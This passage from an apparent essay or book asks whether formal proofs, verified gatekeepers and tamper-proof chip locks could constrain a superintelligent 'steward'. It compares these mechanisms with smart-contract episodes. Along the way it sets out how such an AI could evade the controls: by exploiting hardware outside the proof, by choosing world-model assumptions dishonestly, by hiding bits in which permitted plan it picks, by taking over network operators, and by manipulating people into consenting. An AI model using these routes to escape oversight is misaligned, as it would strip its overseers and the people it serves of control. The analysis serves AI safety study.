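This is true for whole numbers, and the proof takes a line or two. If a saboteur changes "<" to "≤" so that the program reads one slot too many, the checker derives a new statement from the altered code. That statement is false when *i* and *n* are both 10, so it has no valid proof and the host rejects the program. If the saboteur instead makes the total start at 5 rather than 0, the program still passes, and it gives the wrong sum but doesn't read the password. Necula made the general point that tampering either causes the check to fail or leaves a program that still obeys the policy.

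The usual alternative to proof-carrying code is a digital signature, which shows only who supplied a program. Necula considered this weak because trusted people make mistakes and sometimes act maliciously. With proof-carrying code, the host must trust its own checker and policy, but not the program's producer.

Necula's modest examples included a hand-optimised routine for adding up a list and filters for network traffic, and the main theorem concerned safe use of memory on a mathematical model of one processor. The host already controlled the processor, so a program it rejected could not run elsewhere. People living under a steward might lack that advantage.

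### Hardware that runs nothing else

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending that advantage to the whole physical world through provably compliant hardware, meaning devices proved to meet a formal specification. A processor would run only proof-carrying code, a lock would open only for the right key, and an aircraft would not fly into a building. Before a device acted, secure hardware inside it would check that the action complied with a set of rules called a provable contract.

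Their example is terrorists who try to use AI to make a virus. The design software would not produce a dangerous sequence, the data centre would not run uncertified software, the DNA synthesiser would not operate without a proof of safety, and the drones meant to spread the virus would not take off. An attacker would have to defeat all of these barriers. The proposal would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part. The devices would be physically unable to break the rules, so compliance would not depend on fear of a court.

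They argue that this would work against a superintelligence because no system, however intelligent, can "prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". This is right as long as the checker is sound, but a theorem about a machine also depends on the rest of the trusted base. For the list program, the theorem is roughly that *if* the processor carries out each instruction as its manual describes, the program reads only slots 0 to 9. Without refuting that theorem, a superintelligence can look for a situation in which the processor departs from the manual, which the theorem doesn't cover.

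Tegmark and Omohundro also expect most of the powerful proof-carrying software to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as code with proofs attached. Nobody has shown that this is possible for everything a large network can do. If AI could not translate much of a steward's skill into such code, people would have to choose between a verified steward and a more capable one they could not verify.

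### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The list program needed only a description of a processor, but a rule such as "do not flood the town" also needs a description of rivers and rain. In 2024 a group that included Tegmark, Omohundro, David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann proposed a general scheme called Guaranteed Safe AI. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann 2025) summarises its three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that a proposed action meets the specification according to the model.

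Consider a reservoir that holds 80 units of water and overflows at 100. An AI proposes closing the outlet for six hours of repairs. Nobody can predict the rain exactly, so the verifier's model uses a range of 0 to 3 units an hour. In the worst case the reservoir reaches 80 + 6 × 3 = 98, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject a seven-hour closure, which could bring the level to 101. The model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and some things that can't. The drawback is that the verifier will reject many plans that would have turned out fine.

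Andrew Dickson, who criticised the scheme in 2024, doubts that anyone can build models like this for the dangers that matter most. He argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that engineers who use proofs know how little of the world these cover. NASA's engineers used formal tools to check the design of a computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk.

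Dickson thinks the problem is worse in biology. Predicting whether a new virus harms people would, he thinks, require simulating a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The model would also need data on the body's initial state, and a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain made by Google researchers took up 1.4 million gigabytes. Even with a perfect model, he adds, a buyer would need intensive and continuing inspections to tell whether the physical synthesiser matched the one in the proof, down to the last transistor.

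The proponents reply that Dickson asks for more than they promised. Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can include probabilities, so a guarantee might limit the chance of harm without reducing it to zero. Ammann argues that safety often needs much less than a full simulation. To rule out infection, one could compare each protein in a virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model a patch about 100 nanometres in radius to see whether the virus can get in. This test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Omohundro gives a simpler answer, in which a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and the synthesiser would make only those.

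Omohundro's version seems the most practical because it requires proving only that a machine sticks to a list, which takes almost no biology. The board still has to know which sequences are dangerous, but the proof doesn't cover that judgment, so any error in it would be recognizable as an ordinary human mistake. Ammann's version depends much more on biology. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 scheme took shape, had already said in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that biological guarantees would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann was answering this critique among others. Hatfield-Dodds supports verified software but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety.

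Ammann would also protect against errors in the model with a monitor that compares the model's predictions with events. If 4 units of rain fell on the reservoir in an hour, the monitor would detect the error and hand control to a simple backup that opens the outlet. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitors but objects that a real guarantee would make them unnecessary. That is a fair objection to the word "guarantee", though engineers have good reason to combine guarantees with monitors.

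A guarantee becomes less reliable the longer it has to last. If the model has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong in any hour, a guarantee holds for *n* hours with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. This lower bound is 99% for ten hours but only 37% for a thousand hours, or about six weeks. Ammann therefore suggests verifying short plans and shutting the system down, or switching it to a safe mode, if the next plan isn't verified in time. This suits a reservoir, but a steward is supposed to govern for centuries, and shutting it down may leave a civilization undefended.

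Dickson also argued that AI capable of building the necessary models would arrive too late to help. Progress since 2024 has weakened that argument for ordinary software, because AI has become far better at writing proofs. In the steward's case, we assume the superintelligence already exists, and it could surely build a better world model than any human. But it would then be writing the assumptions that are supposed to constrain it. A proof checker can confirm that a plan is safe if rain never exceeds 3 units an hour, but it can't check whether the steward chose that number honestly.

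Ammann says Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for systems that are too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by pure computation. A superintelligence that nobody can overpower may well be capable of that, so the supporters' confidence in the scheme doesn't automatically extend to a superintelligent steward.

### Prove the mind, or guard the door

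Engineers could try to prove that the steward's mind will never choose a forbidden act. A mind verified this way would be safe wherever it ran and whatever machines it controlled. They could instead build a gate that checks each action before it takes effect. This would work even if nobody understood the steward's mind, but it would protect people only if the steward had no way around the gate.

For a mind made of neural networks, the basic method is to calculate the range of outputs that a range of inputs can produce. In a tiny network whose input *x* lies between 0 and 1, one unit might compute *a* = 3*x*, another *b* = 2*x*, and the output might be *a* − *b*. Taken separately, *a* lies between 0 and 3 and *b* between 0 and 2, so the output must lie between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but loose, because the output is just *x*, which stays between 0 and 1. The method doesn't account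 for *a* and *b* rising together. Over many layers, the bounds can become too loose to be useful.

More exact methods keep track of such relationships, but they may have to check a huge number of cases. Many networks use units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, so an exact analysis may have to consider both cases for each unit. With 30 units there are up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and large language models have many millions of units. In the discussion under Ammann's reply, Omohundro agreed that these methods are unlikely to be practical for transformers, the type of network behind today's leading models. He gave this as the reason the proposals concentrate on gates.

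Researchers have done better with small networks that control physical equipment. They look for a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Say a controller changes a battery's temperature each minute from *T* to 0.9*T* + 5, the battery starts below 40 degrees, and it catches fire above 60. The certificate is the condition "*T* is at most 50". The battery starts within that limit, and another minute can't take it above 50, because 0.9 × 50 + 5 is 50. These two short checks therefore cover every future minute. For complicated systems, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), expects neural networks to learn such certificates while a small trusted program checks them. But while someone can measure a battery's temperature, nobody knows of a comparable quantity inside a large AI model that shows how close the model is to seizing someone's house.

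Work on gates is further along because a gate can be a small, ordinary program. The best-known verified program of this kind is seL4, an operating system core that keeps a computer's other programs apart. It has about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof and its tools took roughly 20 person-years. HACMS, a US military research programme, built seL4 and other verified components into real vehicles. According to Ammann, the components withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers, including attacks on a manned helicopter. This is strong evidence that proofs can stop skilled humans from breaking software, though the hackers could not redesign the helicopter.

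The main obstacle to verification was the labour it required. At seL4's rate, verifying ten million lines of code would take about 23,000 years of labour, and in practice the effort has grown faster than the code. AI could reduce this labour. Ammann wrote in the 2025 reply that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a standard set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI systems have since proved research-level theorems. AI has also made code easier to produce. Ammann's 2026 document cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line toolkit for biologists without help, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The toolkit has nearly twice as much code as seL4, but it came without a proof. The document describes a widening gap between how much software AI can write and how much anyone can verify.

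The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder set up by the British government, now aims to close that gap through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's original plan, published in early 2024 under Dalrymple, was more ambitious. It was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through verified gatekeepers.

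The plan changed because AI improved faster than Dalrymple had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the programme no longer needed to train specialised AI, since general models would soon have most of the required skills. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and moved its £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He later handed the programme to Ammann, as ARIA (2026) announced in April.

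By May 2026 Ammann judged a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists continuing work on certificates and the mathematics of uncertainty, and open funding for cybersecurity. The programme is now mostly building the tools that a gatekeeper would need, though it began with the idea of putting powerful AI behind one.

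### A gate for one person's property

The ledger rule that no balance may fall without the owner's signature can serve as the specification for a simple gate. Rosa has savings, a house and some gold coins in a drawer. She also has a signing key, a secret number that lets her sign documents so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge it. The steward may move her property only with her signed consent.

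When the steward wants to transfer something, it sends the gate a request naming the asset, the amount, the recipient, a serial number and an expiry time. Rosa reads the request on her own device and signs it. The gate accepts it only if all four of these conditions hold:

- Rosa is the registered owner of the asset.
- Her signature is valid for the exact text of the request.
- Nobody has used the serial number before.
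- The expiry time has not passed.

Each condition blocks a particular trick. If the signature did not cover the whole text, the steward could get her consent to sell one coin and then change "one" to "all". Without the serial number, it could submit her approval of a £100 payment fifty times and take £5,000. Without the expiry time, it could keep an approval she gave at 30 and use it when she was 80. The gate must also carry out the transfer itself, or the steward could submit one request for checking and carry out another.

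A single transfer needs only a signature. Proofs are more useful for the gate's own software, where engineers have to show that it can't make a transfer that hasn't passed all four checks. They would also help with long-running programs. If Rosa signed a standing order for up to £200 a month, the steward could submit a program to make the payments, with a proof that no month's total could exceed £200. The gate would act as the host in Necula's method, checking the proof before running the program.

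The software is the easy part. For the guarantee to hold, the gate must also control every physical route to Rosa's property:

| Target | How the steward could get around the gate | What the gate must control |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Write to the ledger directly, or replace it with an altered copy | The ledger's storage, its backups and the only connection that can change them |
| House | Edit the land register, or send machines to occupy or demolish the house | The register, and every machine able to force a door or knock down a wall |
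| Gold coins | Send a robot to open the drawer | Every machine that can enter the house |
| Signing key | Copy the key, or show Rosa one request while she signs another | Her device, its screen and the procedure for replacing a lost key |
| The gate itself | Cut its power, turn back its clock, or swap its chips during a repair | Its power supply, clock, spare parts and maintenance |

Money in the ledger is the easiest to protect because it exists only as an entry there, so a gate on the one place where entries can change controls the money. The steward could still make the money worthless by persuading every shop to accept a different currency. The house is much harder to protect, since anything strong enough to break a wall can violate Rosa's right to it. A gate in every existing bulldozer would not be enough, because the steward could build another bulldozer. The gate therefore has to cover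 the factories, and then the machines that could build a new factory. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this when they call for worldwide standards on powerful hardware, so their proposal, which starts with a software check, extends to control over much of industry.

The gate also leaves the steward free to choose among permitted acts, and its choices can carry hidden information. If 1,024 different plans would all pass, choosing one can convey ten bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline. This would work for some problems in engineering or mathematics, but governing rarely has only one acceptable answer, so a steward bound by this rule could seldom act.

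### A lock with a term

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by ARIA, gives the most detailed design for a gate inside a computer. The design would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor can inspect all the data and instructions going in and out, block operations that break a set of rules, and sign statements about what the AI chip has done. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

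The report's binding commitments resemble the time-locked safe that could have held the gambling flatmate's rent. The owner of the chips chooses a set of rules and a term, and not even the owner can remove the rules until the term ends. The guarantee processors prove to outsiders that the rules are in force. Two countries could each promise for twelve months not to train an AI above a certain size, and agree to renew three months before the end. If one failed to renew, the other would have three months' warning. Because neither would want to commit first, they could take turns locking small batches of chips until all the chips were covered.

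A cryptographic commitment fixes only the text of a promise, whereas here the device also prevents its owner from breaking the promise on that device. The report describes its mechanisms as rough sketches, some of which might not be practical. A rule that nobody can change must also be almost perfect from the start, because nobody can repair it later. And although the hardware would let people bind themselves to a promise, they would still need a reason to do so.

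A steward could use the same mechanism. It might lock its chips for ten years to a rule against training a more powerful system, and people could confirm that the lock was in place. But they would have trouble ruling out training on chips they didn't know about. Petrie and colleagues describe a way of proving that something has *not* happened, in which every chip issues receipts for its work and the receipts must add up to the total capacity of the data centres. If the receipts account for all the time of a million known chips, none of those chips took part in a secret training run. The receipts wouldn't cover chips made in a secret factory, such as one under the seabed. Petrie and colleagues also hope for enclosures that resist attack by governments. That is already a difficult goal, and a superintelligence might invent new kinds of chip much faster than a government could.

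### Power over the steward

Every gate described here has to be able to stop the steward, and rival power is the ability to stop whoever breaks a rule. Rosa has a guarantee only if the steward can't defeat the gate, and in that case the steward is no longer beyond everyone's control, at least in the matters the gate covers. A preventive guarantee therefore still requires power over the steward, but moves that power into a mechanism.

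The move still has a benefit. A gate with one fixed rule would differ from the other judges in Hobbes's endless chain, because it could block a transfer of Rosa's house but couldn't order one, and it would have no ambitions or relatives to favour. Unlike Madison's officials, it would need no motive to resist, so nobody could bribe or frighten it. If no one could ever change its rule, the chain might end there.

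A gate this rigid would sometimes be harmful. If a river is about to burst its banks and the steward needs to dig a channel across Rosa's field, the gate will block the work until she signs, even if she is asleep or dead. If the steward's job is to stop attacks, a few seconds' delay could decide a war, and an aggressor might find it easier to jam the gate than to fight the steward. Designers could add an exception for emergencies, but the gate would then need some way to recognise an emergency, and the steward would have a reason to declare one whenever it wanted to bypass the gate.

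Most designers therefore want rules that people can update. In the chip report, the power to update them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the rules can very easily exert great power over the devices. Whoever set the rules for a gate over a steward would have far more power. If a council of seven could change the rule by majority vote, any four members could drop the requirement for Rosa's signature, and the steward would then be free to take her house.

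## What happened when people relied on code instead of an enforcer?

Nobody has built a gate like Rosa's, but since 2015 people have entrusted billions of dollars to programs that work on a similar principle. These programs, called smart contracts, hold money and pay it out by fixed rules, with no bank or court approving each payment. They run on a blockchain, a ledger that many independently owned computers copy and update under shared rules. The best-known blockchain for smart contracts is Ethereum, whose currency is called ether. Enthusiasts like to say "code is law", a phrase they took from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

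Anyone who relies on such a program has to trust both the mechanism and its surroundings. They need confidence that the program will do what its designers say it does, and that people will then get what they were promised. The flatmates with the time-locked safe had to trust both its lock and the gambler who would collect the cash. A proof can strengthen trust in the mechanism, but trust in the surroundings depends on markets, institutions and whoever can replace the mechanism.

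### The exit from The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund without managers. In the spring of 2016, investors sent about $150 million worth of ether to a smart contract and planned to vote on what to finance. The fund's terms stated that the code was the binding agreement and that no English description could change it. Investors who disagreed with the majority could leave and take their share. An attacker exploited this exit, which the designers had added to protect investors in the minority (Osterrieder, 2025). Security researchers had identified the weakness on 9 June, but the contract was already running and nobody could patch it.

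Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares the flaw in the DAO's code to a cash machine that hands over the money before it updates the customer's balance. Suppose an investor owns 10 ether in a pot of 100. When she withdraws, the contract checks that her balance is 10, sends her 10 ether, and then sets her balance to zero. On Ethereum, the recipient can be a program that runs when the ether arrives. If that program requests another withdrawal before the contract updates the balance, the balance is still 10, so the contract sends another 10 ether. Ten withdrawals empty the pot. Setting the balance to zero before sending the ether would have prevented this.

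On 17 June the attacker took nearly 4 million ether, worth $50–60 million. The mechanism failed, and formal verification is a good remedy for such failures, because anyone who had tried to prove that no investor could withdraw more than her balance would have got stuck on this step.

The contract's own rules kept the attacker from spending the stolen ether for several weeks, and friendly hackers used the same flaw to move much of the rest out of the attacker's reach. Ethereum's users spent those weeks arguing about whether to intervene. On 20 July they carried out a hard fork, a change of rules that splits the ledger in two unless everyone adopts it. Buterin (2016), one of Ethereum's founders, reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that the fork had moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. He said that roughly 85% of the miners, the operators who at that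 time added new entries to the ledger, supported the fork.

The fork returned the stolen money to investors, but it broke the promise that Ethereum would never reverse a valid transaction, which other people had relied on. Critics quoted by Fortune (2016) also complained that influential supporters of the fork had a conflict of interest because they had invested in The DAO. A minority refused to switch and kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. By September 2016, its currency was worth $119 million in total, and the thief still held about $7 million of it.

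The miners, developers, exchanges and users who chose which software to run could together override the code. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* reports that Buterin calls this group Ethereum's "social layer". If the thief had controlled most of that group, the fork would not have happened. A steward that ran the computers and the exchanges could likewise rewrite the ledger whenever a contract prevented it from doing what it wanted.

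Courts haven't treated code as the final authority either. In October 2026, a Manhattan jury took about two hours to convict a cybersecurity consultant of fraud and money laundering over the theft of more than $53 million from Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist*. The exchange's own program had paid out the money, but prosecutors said he had exploited bugs in the software.

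### A dollar that depended on buyers

Terra was a blockchain designed in 2018 around tokens meant to hold a steady value. The main one, UST, had a target price of one US dollar. Many such tokens are backed by dollars in a bank, but UST relied on an exchange rule. Anyone could hand in one UST and receive a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA, Terra's other token, or do the reverse. If UST slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of LUNA and make 2 cents. If enough traders did this, their buying would push the price back up.

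The program could create LUNA, but it couldn't make anyone buy it. Redeeming a million UST creates 12,500 new LUNA when LUNA trades at $80, a million at $1, and 100 million at one cent. So as the price falls, each redemption creates more LUNA, which lowers the price further. In May 2022 holders lost confidence and rushed to get out, and about $45 billion of market value disappeared in under a week.

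People lost their savings even though the program had no bug, and a proof that it followed its exchange formula would have remained correct throughout. Holders cared about being able to sell a UST for a dollar, which no programmer could guarantee because it depended on what buyers would pay. Rosa's gate couldn't protect the value of her money either.

People with power over Terra intervened but could not restore UST's dollar peg. A foundation set up to defend the token spent nearly all of its roughly 80,000 bitcoin, the operators halted the blockchain, and holders later voted to start a new one without UST. Ethereum's users had been able to return the stolen ether because it was still on the ledger, but no operator could restore Terra's lost value by editing a ledger.

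An earlier episode is more worrying because it shows that a guarantee's record can mislead. UST had also fallen below a dollar in May 2021 and recovered, and Terra's founder, Do Kwon, publicly credited the algorithm. When he pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025, he admitted concealing that a trading firm had bought UST to help restore the price. For a year, investors had mistaken a rescue for proof that the mechanism worked. People living under a steward could make a similar mistake. If it respected their property for fifty years, they might credit the gate, when the steward could have bypassed it at any time but had no reason to.

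### Contracts without an off switch

Tornado Cash comes closest to what defenders of built-in guarantees have in mind, because its makers gave up control of it. It is a set of smart contracts, first released on Ethereum in 2019, that hide where money came from. A user deposits a fixed sum, such as 1 ether, along with a cryptographic commitment to a secret number. Later she uses a different account to submit a proof that she knows the secret behind one of the deposits, without revealing which one. The contract then pays that account 1 ether. One user donated to Ukraine's war effort this way because he feared Russian hackers would target him.

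At first the developers could change the contracts that held the deposits, known as pools. In 2020 they held a ceremony in which more than 1,100 people contributed secret random numbers to the proof system. Anyone who collected all the secrets could have forged withdrawals, so the system was safe as long as at least one contributor deleted theirs. After the ceremony, the developers gave up their power to alter the pools and could not take it back, although Hobbes thought that whoever can bind himself can also release himself. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) wrote that even if the developers had wanted to keep North Korean hackers out, they would have been "powerless to stop them".

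The pools also withstood a hostile takeover of the voting system in May 2023. Holders of a Tornado Cash token could still vote on optional features, and an attacker persuaded them to approve a proposal with hidden code that gave the attacker a majority of the votes. The attacker stole tokens from the voting contract but couldn't take the ether in the main pools, because no vote could change those pools.

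By then the pools had faced a much stronger opponent, the United States, which imposed sanctions on 8 August 2022 that barred Americans from using Tornado Cash. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including over $455 million stolen by a North Korean hacking group. The contracts kept running, and anyone with an internet connection, including the hackers, could still use them.

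Most users still left Tornado Cash after it was sanctioned. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that its deposits and withdrawals on Ethereum and two other blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month. The Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their money within 18 months. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) also found a lasting drop in transactions and in the variety of users, but it found that net flows into most pools later recovered to above their earlier level. The two studies therefore disagree about how much of the money came back.

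That loss weakened the service even though the code hadn't changed. Willett explained that a pool with only one depositor hides nothing, because everyone can tell whose money is coming out, and that tracing becomes hard only when many people deposit. The contracts could guarantee that a user would get her ether back, but not her privacy, which depended on other people continuing to use them.

### Who lets the transactions through?

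Even the guarantee of withdrawal depended on people. A contract can pay out only if an operator includes the request in a block, the next batch of entries in the ledger. Since September 2022, the operators who choose Ethereum's blocks have been called proposers, and any of them can avoid blocks that contain Tornado Cash transactions. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied the ten largest proposers, and Liberty Street Economics' *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) summarises their findings. Some proposers consistently avoided these transactions, but the two largest, which together chose about 40% of blocks, let them through even though blocks with Tornado Cash transactions paid 15 to 23% less in fees. The researchers concluded that Ethereum's resistance to censorship owed more to large operators who believed in it than to the financial incentives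 in its design.

Users' access to their money depends on having several operators. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if proposers who exclude Tornado Cash transactions choose 90% of the blocks, a user waits ten blocks on average, or two minutes, to withdraw her money. At 99% she waits 20 minutes, and at 100% she never gets it. A majority could also shut her out completely by refusing to build on any block that included her request. A steward that ran all the operators could block every withdrawal without breaking any cryptography. It could also move the deposits out of contracts that supposedly nobody could alter, as Ethereum's users did in 2016.

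The sanctions ended because six users sued the Treasury. On 26 November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in their favour. The court reasoned that the law allowed the Treasury to block property, and that property must be something a person can own. It found that nobody could own the unalterable contracts, since nobody could control them or exclude anyone else from using them. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organisation of the kind the Treasury may sanction. It acknowledged that uncontrollable technology has real drawbacks and left it to Congress to change the law.

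The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. Mondaq's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision* reports that the Treasury described this as its own choice and did not concede that the Fifth Circuit's ruling required it. The users suspected that the government wanted to be able to impose sanctions again. In April the trial judge ruled the sanctions unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing them. Cristodaro and colleagues found almost no recovery in use in data running to June 2025.

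The law could still reach the developers, though not their code. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison for money laundering. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but couldn't agree on two other charges.

Even the US government failed to stop Tornado Cash, which is fair evidence for built-in guarantees. But it failed partly because operators were free to ignore it, and it lifted its sanctions after a court ruled against them. Users therefore still benefited from rival powers that could resist the government, whereas a steward would face no court that could overrule it.

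### One owner for the whole network

These systems had to restrain many parties of roughly comparable strength, and their designers relied on that. Ethereum is secure only if no single party controls most of the network. A ceremony with 1,100 contributors is reassuring because they are unlikely to all be working together, but it would give little reassurance if a steward had supplied every contributor or could read all their computers. The Symantec case also depended on independent browser makers, who could act on what they found in the public logs.

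Engineers could try to bind a steward without a public blockchain by sealing a rule into hardware before the steward became powerful. That would leave no network of operators for it to take over later. Tornado Cash gives this idea some support, since its developers gave up a power and never got it back. But if The DAO's investors had depended on a ledger that nobody could override, the thief would have kept the money. A steward that found a similar flaw in a sealed rule could keep exploiting it for as long as the rule lasted.

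The Ethereum users who rejected the fork had a remedy that people under a steward might lack. They kept the old ledger running, and their holdings were worth something because other people were still willing to buy its currency. Rosa and her neighbours could also keep a copy of the old land register after a steward replaced it. Their copy would still list Rosa as the owner of the house, but the steward would decide who lived there.

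## Can a right be stated precisely enough to prove that it is respected?

Even if engineers sealed a gate around Rosa's property that no steward could bypass or replace, a proof about the gate would establish only that it enforces its specification. The ledger rule requires only a valid signature, and a steward could get one by talking Rosa into signing.

### Rules that formalize well

Access permissions can be written as a list of pairs. If the pair (Rosa's doctor, Rosa's medical file) is on the list, the doctor may open the file. The rule is that no program gives a file to anyone unless the pair of that person and that file is on the list. A spending limit can be written as a limit on a sum. For every day *t*, the payments from Rosa's account in the 30 days up to *t* must total at most £200. Both rules mention only things that the computer itself records, so a proof that they are respected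 doesn't have to cover anything outside the computer.

A ban on running certain code takes more care to state. A list of forbidden hashes would be easy to evade, because changing one character of a program changes its hash. The ban could instead cover every program that behaves in a certain way, such as by copying Rosa's file, but a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953 implies that no general method can always tell from a program's text how it will behave. Designers can avoid this problem by running only programs that come with a proof that they don't copy the file, as proof-carrying code does. Some harmless programs will then never run because nobody has found a proof for them.

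A few rules about the physical world can also be stated precisely enough to prove that they are respected. The essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* recommends Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal account of how a car must drive to avoid causing accidents, though other drivers may still hit it. One of its rules sets the minimum gap to the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes a second to react and then slows by at least 5 metres per second each second, while the front car can slow by at most 8. The rear car needs up to 20 metres to react and 40 to stop, and the front car travels at least 25 before it stops, so a gap of 35 metres is enough. The formula was possible partly because drivers and courts already agreed, more or less, on who is to blame when one car runs into the back of another.

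People agree less about what bodily integrity requires. A rule that no machine may touch a person without her signature would stop a robot paramedic from treating someone who is unconscious, but would let the steward fill her bedroom with smoke. If smoke counts as touching, so does warm air from a heater, and the rule then needs a definition of harmless contact. Property rights raise a similar problem, because a land register can fix Rosa's boundary to within a few centimetres but doesn't settle whether the steward may make noise next door, how much, or whether the steward may build a tower that leaves her garden in permanent shade. Freedom from manipulation is harder still to define, since people also use persuasion to change each other's minds for good reasons.

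### Rosa's consent in five drafts

Rosa wants nobody to take her house without her consent. Under the first draft of the rule, the house may not change hands without her valid signature. The steward obeys this rule but writes to her every evening for a month, and on the last evening she signs. Among a million possible letters, each with a one-in-ten-thousand chance of persuading her, about a hundred would work. A steward that could predict her reactions would send one of those.

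Wei Dai, who wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library, raised this problem in 2012 in *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* In Dai's example, someone builds an impregnable fortress, and an AI then uses an extremely convincing but wrong argument to persuade the owner to adopt the AI's goals. Dai asked whether the owner has kept any property rights, and whether anyone could define "subverted" without referring to a person's goals. Dai had once hoped that better security would protect people from superintelligent machines, but concluded that security in this general sense is about as hard as building an AI with good goals.

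A second draft requires every statement the steward makes to Rosa to be true. The steward sends her an accurate report of each burglary within five miles but doesn't mention that her street has never had one. The designers could require it to include everything relevant, but then they would have to define "relevant", and a complete answer might run to ten thousand pages that she would never read.

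The designers might instead make Rosa wait 30 days without hearing from the steward and then confirm her decision with an independent adviser. A computer can easily enforce the wait, but "independent" is hard to define. An adviser who has never taken money from the steward may still get all her news from it. And if the steward has spent ten years shaping the town's opinions, it can influence the decision without contacting Rosa in the last 30 days.

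A fourth draft allows the sale only if Rosa would have agreed without the steward's influence. This is closer to what people mean by manipulation, but it requires predicting what Rosa would have decided if she had grown up in a world the steward did not govern, and nobody can check that prediction. It also forbids sales prompted by good advice. If the steward shows Rosa that the cliff under her house is about to collapse, she is right to sell, but the draft forbids the sale if she would not have agreed to it without the warning.

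So in a fifth draft, the test is whether Rosa, fully informed and with time to reflect, would approve of how the steward changed her mind. This handles the cliff, but it requires definitions of "fully informed" and "reflect". Someone also has to work out what she would conclude, and probably only the steward could do that.

Dai's conclusion looks right for consent but is too sweeping for a spending limit, which needs no theory of anyone's goals. In August 2024, Dai made the same argument to Steve Omohundro in an online discussion of provably safe AI. Omohundro agreed that important philosophical questions lie ahead but saw no need to solve them all now. He suggested starting with mechanisms such as voting rules and prediction markets, where engineers could prove that a system implements the mechanism correctly. Dai thought this was feasible but far less ambitious, and pointed out that cryptographers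 had needed decades to define much simpler concepts.

Courts decide whether rights were respected without using a formula. When a client makes a surprisingly large gift to her solicitor, English judges presume that the solicitor used undue influence, and the solicitor has to show that she acted freely. The judge can consider evidence about that particular solicitor and client, which a specification written in advance can't include. Nick Szabo, who coined the term "smart contract", defended accumulated legal practice in reply to Dai's 2012 post. He argued that millions of people had refined the law over more than a thousand years and tested it on real disputes, so a philosophy invented from scratch could not compete. A lawyer in the same discussion objected that the law is full of back doors, "called legislators", and depends on the individuals who apply its force.

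### The British Nationality Act as a program

If the law already defines rights wisely, perhaps programmers could simply translate it into code. In 1986, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, by Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues, turned much of a 1981 statute into rules that a computer could run. Under one rule, roughly, a person is a British citizen from birth if she was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect and, at the time of her birth, had a parent who was a British citizen or settled in the country. Given the facts about a family, the program could determine whether the child was a citizen and list the rules it had used.

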